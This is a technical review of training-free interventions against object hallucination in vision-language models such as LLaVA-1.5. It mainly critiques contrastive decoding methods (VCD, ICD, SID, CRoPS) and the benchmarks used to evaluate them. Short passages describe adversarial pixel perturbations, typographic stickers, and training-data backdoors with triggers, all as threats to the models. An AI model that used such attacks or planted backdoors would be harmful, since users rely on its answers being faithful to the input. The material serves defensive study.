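# Training-free interventions in vision-language models: gains, costs and comparison with fine-tuning

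## How vision-language models fail, and where they can be changed without training

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about what a picture contains. Most open models join two networks that were first trained separately: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of vectors, and a language model, which reads those vectors together with the user's words and writes the answer. One exception is Fuyu-8B, which has no separate encoder and takes in raw image patches (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*).

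Vision-language models mention objects that are not in the picture, and an attacker can make them answer wrongly by altering a picture slightly. The usual remedy is more training. Training-free interventions try to fix the same problems with less compute by changing the model's computation without gradient training, either for each answer or through a single edit beforehand.

### From the picture to the answer

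A user shows LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a dining table with no chair near it and asks, "Is there a chair in the image?" LLaVA-1.5, still a common test bed in 2026, is the successor to LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

In LLaVA-1.5, the picture first goes to CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP takes images of 336 by 336 pixels (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). It divides each image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch.

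The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own word vectors have a different length and meaning. A small network called the projector converts them. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix, $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ the converted ones; LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers. In a version with a larger language model, described in *X-LLaVA* (2024), the projector converts 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, join the question's tokens in one sequence and vastly outnumber them. *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of visual tokens at 576 to more than 4,000 per input.

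The sequence then passes through the language model's layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version. Each layer updates a vector for every token, its hidden state, and the step that moves information from one token to another is attention. From each hidden state the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Token $i$ gives token $j$ the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

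where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and it receives the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. The weights of one token add up to 1, so the patches showing the table compete with the words of the question for a fixed budget. A token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. If the image stands first in the prompt, the visual tokens therefore pass through all the layers unaffected by the question, and only the words after them can look back.

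Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads, and each head has its own table of weights, called an attention map. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 maps. For each answer token, these maps contain 589,824 weights on the 576 visual tokens, so there are many places to intervene.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Yes" gets 52% and "No" 48%, greedy decoding always picks "Yes", while sampling picks "No" about half the time. Changing only the decoding setting can therefore change a model's benchmark result.

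The computation has two phases. During prefill the model processes the image and the question in one parallel pass and, as *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) describes, also produces the first output token. It stores every token's keys and values, layer by layer, in the KV cache. During decoding it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, and each new token compares its query with the stored keys, which spares the model from recomputing everything before it. Zhang and colleagues give the size of the cache as roughly

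$$2 \cdot L \cdot N \cdot D \cdot r \cdot P$$

bytes, for $L$ layers, $N$ tokens so far, hidden states of $D$ numbers and $P$ bytes per number; $r$ is the ratio of key-value heads to query heads and equals 1 in older designs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B at 16-bit precision, with $D$ = 4,096, that comes to about half a megabyte per token and 300 megabytes for the image.

What an intervention can change depends on whether it acts during prefill or decoding. If the answer to the chair question is a single token, prefill determines it, and a method that acts only on later decoding steps cannot change it. In a 200-token caption, however, decoding produces every token after the first.

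### Six places to intervene

| Place | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Pixels: cropping, blurring, added noise | Once per image, before encoding |
| Image encoder | Its attention or its output vectors | Once per image |
| Attention map | How much weight tokens give to the image | In chosen layers, during prefill, decoding or both |
| Hidden state | A direction that someone adds or removes | In chosen layers, for each token, or once by editing weights |
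| KV cache | Stored keys and values | Typically once, between prefill and decoding |
| Output scores | The scores just before the choice of a token | At every output token |

Each row has published methods. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reviews TTC, which adds a counter-perturbation to a suspect image, and AOM, which moves the encoder's output vector towards a cleaner one. Later in the pipeline, PAI raises the attention weights on visual tokens, and VCD, a form of contrastive decoding, subtracts the scores the model gives for a distorted copy of the image. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) alters the cached keys and values before decoding begins, so one change affects every token generated from that cache.

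There is some overlap between the rows of the table. For example, in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) take the difference between attention maps from two layers of the language model to find the relevant part of the picture, then change the pixel input by feeding that part back in as a new image.

Song and colleagues set the visual tokens to zero at one layer at a time, in seven models and on six question-answering datasets. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this at certain early layers but hardly changed beyond layers 18 to 20, which suggests that by then the text tokens already contained the image information needed to answer. LLaVA-1.5 was an exception, with a second drop near layer 29 that the Qwen models did not show. On this evidence, boosting image attention in the late layers would have little effect in some models but may still matter in LLaVA-1.5,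 so an intervention tuned on LLaVA-1.5 may not work as well in other models.

Part of the drop may come from the disruption itself, because no model was trained with a block of zeros as input. The same group also read answers out of Qwen2.5-VL's intermediate layers and found almost none correct before layer 18. That fits their account, but it would also happen if the output step, which is trained to work with the last layer, could not decode the earlier ones.

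### What goes wrong

In most of this research, object hallucination means naming or affirming an object that is not in the image. Bai and colleagues use the term more broadly and distinguish errors of category (a bench that is not there), attribute (blossoms called pink that are another colour) and relation (people described as "standing around" someone when they are elsewhere). Leaving an object out is also a mistake, but researchers mostly ignore it, partly because human judges mind it less.

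Models tend to invent objects that are common in photographs or that often appear with something in the picture. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) studied captions of pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with object labels. In the four models analysed, roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent objects in the collection. In pictures with a dining table, around 60% were among the ten objects that most often appear alongside one. The chair question is hard because tables usually come with chairs.

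Some of these failures come from the training data. Liu and colleagues produced LLaVA's 158,000 training conversations by giving a text-only GPT-4 each picture's captions and object positions, but not the picture itself. Bai and colleagues point out that a language model working this way can add invented details to the data.

The other failures occur when something in the image misleads the model. The first cause is written text. If a photograph shows a mug with the word "chair" printed on it, a model asked whether there is a chair may answer "yes" because of the word. This can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause it with a sticker.

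Adversarial noise does need an attacker. He looks for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that makes the model's error as large as possible while staying too small to notice:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(C(x+\delta, t), y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $t$ the text, $C$ the model's output, $y$ the right answer, $L$ the measure of error and $\epsilon$ the maximum size of the change to the image. Fu and Zhang report that when $\epsilon$ is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the accuracy of a small CLIP model used on its own to classify a set of food photographs falls from 83.9% to 0.7%. LLaVA uses a larger CLIP model for vision, so it is vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but these figures don't apply to it. Results for any defence also depend on whether the attacker knew about it and designed the attack to defeat it (an adaptive attack).

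A backdoor is a fault in the weights. An attacker creates it by tampering with the training data so that a small pattern in an image, the trigger, appears with an answer the attacker chose. The trained model behaves normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary testing is a poor way to find the backdoor.

### Counting the errors

Li and colleagues proposed POPE, which consists of questions like the one about the chair. Half are about objects in the picture and half are about absent objects. POPE has three subsets, which differ in whether the absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture ("adversarial"). The common set-up, as described in *Nullu* (2024), uses 500 images with six questions each, or 3,000 questions per subset. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with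 Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) runs all three subsets on three image collections, for a total of 27,000 questions.

Papers usually report accuracy or F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model affirms). A model that answers "yes" to everything gets 50% accuracy but an F1 of 66.7, which makes it look better than it is. In 2023, the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the random subset, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a shortage of yes/no questions in its training data. LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on better data, reached an F1 of 87.3 on random, 86.1 on popular and 84.2 on adversarial questions.

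More recent baselines lean toward answering "no", which changes what a gain on POPE means. *MHSA* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for correcting attention maps on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered "yes" only 40.9% of the time when unmodified. The correction raised F1 by 7.4 points, almost entirely through recall, while precision fell from 95.3% to 92.5%. Over 3,000 questions, those figures imply that the model wrongly reported an absent object as present about 58 times before the correction and about 113 times after it, even though its overall accuracy improved. An F1 score reported without precision and the share of "yes" answers can hide this increase.

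The balance between questions about present and absent objects also matters. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE, but adds a second test with three absent objects for every present one. A model that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time on the second test.

CHAIR measures free captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions:

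$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" gives the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone. One system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. One of the three objects mentioned (person, phone, bench) is invented, so the caption's CHAIR-I is 1/3. A second system wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which mentions two objects and invents neither. Across both captions, one of the five object mentions is invented, so CHAIR-I is 20%, and one of the two captions contains an invented object, so CHAIR-S is 50%. The caption with the bench scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, at 0.87 against 0.54.

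The second caption also got its perfect score by describing less. A method that makes captions shorter or vaguer will lower CHAIR without improving the model's grasp of the image, so careful papers also report recall. CHAIR also counts only invented objects that match a list of 80 COCO objects and their synonyms, which includes benches but not fences.

CHAIR-S is also sensitive to the prompt. Li and colleagues measured 32.7% for LLaVA when they requested "a short caption" and 62.7% when they requested "a brief description". *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, which would probably produce even higher rates. Many evaluations use 500 images, as *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) does. With a rate near 50%, the standard error is then about two percentage points, so a one-point improvement is weak evidence by itself.

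MME and AMBER also come up often. MME is a broad set of mostly yes/no questions, scored in points, not percentages (LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 1,510.7 on the perception part). Its hallucination subset covers the existence, number, position and colour of objects, according to *Generate, but Verify* (2025). AMBER extends POPE's yes/no format to attributes and relations.

### How much training is "training-free"?

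The alternative to these interventions is fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further using gradients. One kind, instruction tuning, uses example questions and answers. LLaVA's training first updated only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then the projector and language model together, on the 158,000 conversations. For LLaVA-1.5 the two stages took about 26 hours on eight A100 processors. Another kind, preference training, uses pairs of better and worse answers. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the main model is then trained to give answers that this model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate model and trains on the pairs directly. A third kind, adversarial fine-tuning, uses attacked images. TeCoA trains CLIP's encoder to match these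 images with the right text. FARE needs no labels and trains the encoder to keep its vectors for attacked images close to those for the clean originals.

"Training-free" methods differ in how much example data they need. Fixed rules such as VCD and PAI need none, but someone still has to choose a strength and often a layer, and may use data to do so. ViCrop, which crops images by attention, uses layer 14 in InstructBLIP and layer 17 in LLaVA, which Song and colleagues criticise as hand-tuning for each model. If the tuning used questions from the benchmark, the results overstate how well the method works.

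Other methods need a calibration step. Their designers run the model on, for example, a few hundred examples with and without hallucinations, record the hidden states, and compute a direction that separates the two groups. This requires no gradient steps, but the result depends on the examples. Some defences against adversarial images (R-TPT and TAPT) go further and optimise a new prompt for every test image. Fu and Zhang classify these as test-time adaptation and reserve "training-free" for methods that leave all parameters unchanged.

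MHSA is not training-free under any strict definition. Ding and colleagues freeze the vision-language model, but they train an add-on network that takes the attention weights on the image and outputs a correction. They call the network lightweight, but for LLaVA-1.5-7B it has 589,824 inputs, as many outputs and hidden layers of 512 units, which gives about 600 million weights, nearly a tenth as many as the model it corrects. It also learns from labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions, and in the main experiments they come from the same dataset. When Ding and colleagues removed the training signal from the correct answers, F1 on Qwen2.5-VL dropped to 84.2, below the unmodified model's 85.6. The gain depended on supervised training, so the fair comparison for MHSA is with fine-tuning on the same questions.

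## Contrastive decoding and the dispute over its gains

Contrastive decoding adjusts a model's output scores. For every token, the model runs once normally and once with its input or computation deliberately impaired, and the method subtracts the second set of scores from the first. The technique comes from text-only language models, where a weak "amateur" model ran alongside the main one and the method lowered the scores of words that only the amateur favoured. In a vision-language model, the amateur is usually the same model with degraded visual information.

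The papers that introduced these methods reported clear gains on POPE, and contrastive decoding became one of the most popular training-free ways to reduce object hallucination. Two later studies attribute most of the gains to other causes. Their case against VCD, the best-known version, is strong, although some of their comparisons are slightly unfair and a few of their conclusions are stronger than their results support.

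### How the subtraction works

Let $z(y)$ be the score that the normal run gives to a candidate token $y$, and $z'(y)$ the score from the impaired run. The model then chooses its next token using

$$z_{cd}(y) = (1+\alpha)\, z(y) - \alpha\, z'(y)$$

The contrastive score is the normal score plus $\alpha$ times the difference between the two runs' scores. At $\alpha = 0$ the normal score is unchanged, and the common setting is $\alpha = 1$.

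VCD, which Leng and colleagues published in 2023, impairs the picture by mixing it with random noise:

$$v' = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_T}\, v + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_T}\, \epsilon$$

Here $v$ is the image, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_T$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ above) shrinks as the number of noise steps $T$ grows. ICD, from Wang and colleagues in 2024, puts a misleading role instruction in front of the prompt and leaves the image unchanged. SID, which Huo and colleagues published later that year, ranks the visual tokens by the attention they receive in the language model's early layers, then runs the remaining layers on only the lowest-ranked ones. It leaves both the image and the prompt unchanged. Because the sequence is shorter, SID's second run takes less compute than VCD's, which roughly doubles the running time.

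All three rest on the same theory of hallucination. If a model gets little information from an image of a table, it should rely on its general associations with tables and report a chair. Subtracting the impaired run's scores should then remove this bias and keep the visual evidence. Suppose the normal run scores "Yes" 0.5 above "No", and the impaired run scores it 2 above. At $\alpha = 1$ the new margin is $2 \times 0.5 - 2 = -1$, and the answer changes to "No".

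Subtraction can also promote nonsense, because a token that is very unlikely in the normal run may be even more unlikely in the impaired one. VCD, ICD and SID therefore add a plausibility constraint. It keeps a token only if the normal run gives it a probability of at least

$$p(y) \ge \beta \max_w p(w)$$

and sets the probability of everything else to zero. The usual threshold is $\beta = 0.1$, so a token survives if it is at least a tenth as probable as the favourite. On a yes/no question this deletes any answer with a probability below 1/11, or about 9%. The constraint has nothing to do with images or with hallucination, but it turns out to matter a good deal.

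### The shift towards "Yes"

The theory holds only if the impaired model says that absent objects are present. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested this in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, using POPE's random COCO questions, half of which are about objects in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B normally answered "Yes" 39.2% of the time, but only 28.2% with VCD's noisy picture and 23.6% with SID's leftover visual tokens. So the impaired model mostly fails to see things. In one picture, LLaVA counted four pieces of uncut fruit without noise, then three, two and none as the noise increased.

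Subtracting a run that leans towards "No" pushes the answer towards "Yes". Take a normal margin of −0.5, which means that the model gives "Yes" about 38%, and an impaired margin of −3. At $\alpha = 1$ the new margin is

$$2 \times (-0.5) - (-3) = +2$$

and "Yes" now has 88%. The plausibility constraint doesn't prevent this, since 38% is well above a tenth of 62%. If there is a chair, the subtraction has corrected an oversight. If there isn't, it has produced a hallucination. Nothing in the calculation depends on which of these is true.

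Whether such a shift raises accuracy depends on how often the model already answered "Yes". On the random COCO questions, LLaVA answered "Yes" too rarely, and VCD raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial questions from GQA, another image collection, LLaVA already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding for both comparisons, so only the subtraction changed.

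Yin and colleagues also built two sham methods, neither of which could plausibly help a model see better, to show how little a gain on POPE proves. One adds the sentence "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other answers "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The table gives the results of both methods for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO. The accuracies are those Yin and colleagues reported. The counts of absent objects that the model said were present were calculated from their accuracies and shares of "Yes" answers, given 1,500 questions about absent objects in each subset.

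| Method, greedy decoding | Random: accuracy | Random: absent objects affirmed | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | about 32 | 83.6% | about 135 |
| VCD | 88.6% | about 117 | 81.9% | about 318 |
| SID | 87.9% | about 68 | 82.3% | about 234 |
| Sham: added sentence | 87.6% | about 39 | 83.7% | about 155 |
| Sham: close calls become "Yes" | 89.6% | about 69 | 83.6% | about 248 |

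VCD gained accuracy on the random questions because LLaVA recognised more of the objects that were there, about 85% instead of 76%. But the number of objects it hallucinated nearly quadrupled, even though VCD is meant to reduce hallucination.

The sham methods also match VCD in larger models. With LLaVA-1.5-13B on the random questions, they reached 90.2% and 90.0%, against 89.2% for VCD and 86.7% for the unmodified model. They also lower accuracy where VCD does. On the adversarial questions from A-OKVQA, a third image collection, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78.8% unmodified, 75.5% with VCD and 75.0% with close calls set to "Yes".

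This comparison shows that POPE accuracy isn't enough to distinguish VCD from a method that just biases the model toward one answer. It doesn't quite show that VCD works that way, since two methods can reach similar scores through different mechanisms.

### What the constraint contributes

Many papers on contrastive methods report gains over a model that samples its answers. POPE questions have only two possible answers, yes or no, so sampling has no benefit and lowers accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 87.1% on the random COCO questions with greedy decoding and 83.6% with sampling.

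The plausibility constraint recovers part of that loss even without the subtraction. When asked whether there was a cell phone in a picture that had none, LLaVA gave "Yes" a probability of 8.8% and "No" 91.2%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is 9.12%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and the model always answers "No", as it would under greedy decoding.

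Yin and colleagues then switched off the subtraction, kept the constraint and sampled as before. On GQA, accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 77.3% to 78.6% on popular questions and from 75.1% to 76.3% on adversarial ones. Full VCD reached 78.7% and 76.4%, so the subtraction added 0.1 percentage points to each.

The constraint accounts for less than half of VCD's gain on the random COCO questions, although Yin and colleagues say it accounts for nearly all the gains. The constraint alone raised sampling from 83.6% to 85.4%, while VCD reached 87.8%. The difference presumably comes from the shift towards "Yes", which helps on that subset. On GQA, their results for the three models show that the constraint added 1.2 to 1.6 points, less than the benefit of about 2.5% that they report. "Reduces to greedy" is also too strong. The constraint closed about half of the gap between sampling and greedy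 decoding on all three COCO subsets, because any answer with a probability above 9% can still be sampled.

On GQA, greedy decoding with no intervention scored 89.4%, 84.0% and 80.9% on the random, popular and adversarial questions, while sampling with VCD scored 86.6%, 78.7% and 76.4%. VCD improved on sampling alone in every subset, but switching from sampling to greedy decoding without VCD produced a larger gain.

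Outside POPE, VCD lowered scores even under greedy decoding. On MME, the perception score fell from 1,475.1 to 1,389.9, and the cognition score, which covers tasks such as reasoning, fell from 349.6 to 294.6. SID reduced scores by nearly as much. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the model having no bias towards "No" on MME for the shift to correct.

### A test inside the model

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the subtraction responds to hallucination at all. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images, once with the normal input and once with the impaired input, and recorded the margin between "Yes" and "No" each time. At $\alpha = 1$, contrastive decoding adds the difference between these two margins to the normal-input margin.

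The analysis covered only questions that the model answered with "Yes". In the VCD runs, 3,453 of these answers were correct and 257 were hallucinations. A useful correction should push the hallucinations towards "No" more strongly than the correct answers, and ideally leave the correct answers alone. This was measured with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a stronger push towards "No" than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance.

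VCD's AUC was 0.523 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55). On average, it pushed hallucinations towards "Yes" by 3.32 and correct answers by 3.60. It moved 96.5% of the hallucinations in the wrong direction, so a larger $\alpha$ would make the problem worse.

Bendre and colleagues also checked whether the test could have missed a real effect. They built an artificial correction that used a separate estimate of whether the object was present, and the test gave it an AUC of about 0.89. When they mixed small amounts of this correction into VCD's own shift, the test detected it at about one twenty-fourth of the shift's average size. Because the test is this sensitive, its null result for VCD is some evidence against a real effect.

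The information VCD needed was available in the model's hidden states. By layer 8, a simple classifier trained on them could detect whether the object was present (AUC 0.958), and by layer 12 one could predict whether the model was about to hallucinate (0.970). To follow the answer as it formed, Bendre and colleagues used the "logit lens", which feeds an intermediate layer's hidden state straight into the model's final output step. VCD's shift stayed close to zero through layer 12, peaked at 17.88 in layer 19 and then shrank to 3.32 by the end. The size of that peak may be inaccurate, because the output step works with the last layer and may distort results from earlier ones. The AUC of 0.523 comes from the last layer, so it doesn't have this problem.

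Their explanation for the failure is that both runs still contain the information about the object, so it cancels in the subtraction. This explanation fits ICD, which leaves the picture intact. A classifier could tell from ICD's impaired run whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.940. The explanation fits VCD and SID less well, because their impaired runs had lost a good part of that information (AUCs of 0.777 and 0.799).

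ICD and SID did better than chance on the main test, with AUCs of 0.639 and 0.691. ICD's shifts average −0.17 on hallucinations and −0.06 on correct answers, which is too small to matter when the typical answer has a margin of about 3. SID pushed correct answers towards "Yes" by 3.11 and hallucinations by only 1.61. Bendre and colleagues dismiss this difference because both pushes go the wrong way and because hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in SID's shift. But hallucinations make up only 7% of the "Yes" answers, and with groups that uneven, even a moderate difference explains very little of the variation. If the groups were the same size, an AUC of 0.69 would correspond to about 11% of the variation. SID's shift seems to contain a weak signal about hallucination alongside a larger general push towards "Yes".

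Another experiment by Bendre and colleagues shows that the weak signal didn't help on POPE. They replaced the subtraction with one fixed number, added to the margin of every question regardless of the picture. The best number, +0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. Adding 0.84 to the margin is the same as answering "Yes" whenever its probability exceeds about 30%. Yin and colleagues' second sham method does the same thing if its threshold for a close call is set at about 40 percentage points.

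The comparison may favor the constant, because they chose it using the answers to the same questions they scored. In a fairer test that requires no answers, they applied each method's average shift to every question. Accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48% for VCD and from 85.89% to 86.43% for SID, but fell by 0.11 points for ICD. For VCD and SID, then, the part of the shift that varied from picture to picture made the answers worse.

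VCD gets its gains by changing answers from "No" to "Yes". The AUC test can't show whether it changes the right ones, because that test only includes questions that already had a "Yes". The comparison with the constant includes all 9,000 questions, and the constant does better than VCD at changing the right answers.

Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that they did the internal analysis on one model and one benchmark, but the behaviour they measured agrees closely with Yin and colleagues' earlier study. Bendre and colleagues found that VCD raised the share of "Yes" answers from 41.2% to 48.2%. In the earlier study, the average share across the three COCO subsets rose from 40.7% to 49.4%. Average accuracy on those subsets was 85.5% without VCD and 85.6% with it. Both groups thus found that VCD improves accuracy little or not at all on the COCO part of POPE when the model decodes greedily.

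### Captions

Yes/no questions are a poor test of contrastive decoding, because the shift towards "Yes" obscures any other effect. Captioning doesn't involve yes/no answers, so the theory might hold up better there.

Contrastive decoding increased object hallucination in Yin and colleagues' runs with greedy decoding. CHAIR-S, the share of captions with an invented object, rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID. These rates are low for LLaVA-type models, which suggests that the captions were short.

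Bendre and colleagues used 500 COCO pictures and the prompt "Describe this image in detail." Their CHAIR-S results, in percent, were:

| Condition | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD, β = 0.1 | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID, β = 0.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only, β = 0.1 | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

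They conclude that no contrastive method matches greedy decoding. The table supports this as practical advice, but the VCD and SID rows almost certainly come from sampling. The paper gives a sampling temperature of 1.0 for its captions, and elsewhere it reports the same VCD and SID figures as averages over three runs with different random seeds. SID has no random component of its own, so changing the seed would make no difference under greedy decoding. Comparing those rows with the greedy one therefore mixes the effect of the contrastive method with the effect of sampling, and Yin and colleagues' greedy runs are the fairer comparison.

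The table also allows a fair comparison between each method and sampling with the constraint only, since both sample with the same $\beta$ and differ only in the subtraction. Adding VCD's subtraction raised CHAIR-S by 3.8 points on LLaVA, 5.3 on Qwen and 3.8 on InternVL. CHAIR-S also rose by 3.8 points in Yin and colleagues' greedy runs. With 500 images, a difference of this size in one model could be chance, but the score rose in every comparison. SID worsened the score on Qwen and InternVL and improved it by 1.6 points on LLaVA, which is within the noise.

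The constraint moves sampling towards greedy decoding, but less than Bendre and colleagues suggest when they attribute its gains to that move. They compared the vocabulary of answers to 60 questions, on a scale where 1 means that two answers use exactly the same tokens. For LLaVA, the overlap between sampled and greedy answers was 0.34 without the constraint, 0.41 at the usual $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.97 at $\beta = 1$. At the usual setting, the model's captions are still fairly different from greedy ones, but it no longer samples the long tail of improbable words, which is probably where many invented objects come from.

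They also checked whether the subtraction lowers the scores of invented objects while the model writes. Among the objects that appeared in LLaVA's captions, VCD had raised the scores of 66.5% of the invented ones and 61.1% of the real ones. These percentages overstate how often VCD raises scores, because a word is more likely to appear in the caption if its score goes up. A second count avoids this bias by including every object among the top ten candidates at each step, chosen or not. In that count, VCD raised the scores of 49.7% of the invented objects and 53.3% of the real ones, which is close to no effect.

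Counting rises and falls is a crude measure, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between candidates matter, and on these SID again looks better than its critics allow. Among the leading candidates, its average change to the score was higher for real objects than for invented ones in all three models: 0.51 against −0.19 in LLaVA, 0.57 against 0.23 in Qwen and 1.08 against 0.43 in InternVL. For VCD and ICD, the two averages hardly differed.

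Finally, Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the subtraction with random numbers of about the same average size and spread. On LLaVA, VCD did worse than its random substitute, with a CHAIR-S of 57.2% against 51.4%, and SID did about as well as its own, with 51.8% against 51.5%. The random numbers matched to VCD were small, with a standard deviation of 0.38, and probably left the captions much as they would have been with the constraint alone (53.4%).

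### Conflicting measurements of VCD

Estimates of how much VCD damages captions differ widely. *ClearSight* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), which proposes a rival method that edits attention maps, reports that VCD lowered CIDEr, the caption-similarity score, by 45% on NoCaps. This captioning benchmark includes many objects that COCO doesn't cover. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* reports a drop of only 3% on NoCaps, from 83.8 with greedy decoding to 81.2 with VCD.

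Part of the conflict is between *ClearSight*'s own figures. The 45% figure appears only where the paper motivates its method. In its main results, under greedy decoding, VCD lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 78.7 to 65.7 and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 82.6 to 68.9. Both are drops of about 17%, although the text gives the loss as 18% in one place and 19% in another. The paper doesn't explain why the 45% figure is so much larger.

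Neither paper explains the remaining difference, 17% against 3%. Sampling may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because *The Mirage of Performance Gains* also reports sampled runs, in which VCD lowered the score only from 81.4 to 80.9. The amount of noise, the value of $\alpha$ or the prompt may have differed. If the runs used the same 7B model, the scores without VCD already differ by about five points, so something else in the set-up must have differed too. CIDEr is also sensitive to wording and length, so a change in style can lower the score by many points even if the captions contain no new invented objects. The safest reading is that VCD lowers caption quality by an amount that depends heavily on its settings, and that the 45% shouldn't be taken as a typical loss.

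The two papers also disagree about POPE. In *ClearSight*, VCD barely shifted LLaVA-1.5-7B towards "Yes" on the random COCO questions. The share of present objects the model recognised rose from 81.5% to 81.8%, and precision rose from 94.2% to 94.4%. *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, by the same authors, implies that the share recognised jumped from 76% to 85% with the same model and greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues ran VCD's official code and found the larger shift, so the figures in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* are better supported. But *ClearSight* shows that some configurations of VCD have very little effect in either direction, so the settings behind any VCD baseline are worth checking.

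### Several impaired runs, or fewer interventions

Newer methods keep the subtraction but change what they subtract, or when. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's predictions with and without the picture and found that the difference shrinks as the caption grows, because the model relies more and more on what it has already written. An impaired run that only lacks the picture then produces nearly the same scores as the normal run, so subtracting them changes little at the point where hallucinations are most common.

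Their method, CRoPS, subtracts two impaired runs. The first is SID's, with only the least attended visual tokens. The second has no picture at all and also loses the most attended words of the prompt and the caption so far. In terms of log-probabilities,

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\log p - \alpha_1 \log p_{\text{image}} - \alpha_2 \log p_{\text{image+text}}$$

up to normalisation. The first weight stays at 1, and the second grows with the position $t$ in the caption as $\alpha_2 = e^{0.02t} - 1$. (The paper's algorithm listing attaches the growing weight to the first run instead, so one of the two must be a slip.)

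On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 57.0% to 39.5%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.3%. In the same test, CHAIR-S was 48.9% with SID and 53.3% with VCD. It fell less on newer models, from 37.4% to 33.2% on LLaVA-NeXT and from 33.2% to 26.9% on Qwen2-VL.

The baseline for all these results is sampling. Anand and colleagues drew tokens at temperature 1 from the most probable 90% of the distribution, and they give no result for greedy decoding. The omission matters more than usual because the weight in CRoPS grows from about 0.2 at the tenth token to 6.4 at the hundredth and 54 at the two-hundredth. Weights that large exaggerate every difference between candidates, so late in a caption CRoPS probably takes the top token almost always, even though it nominally samples, while the baseline still draws at random.

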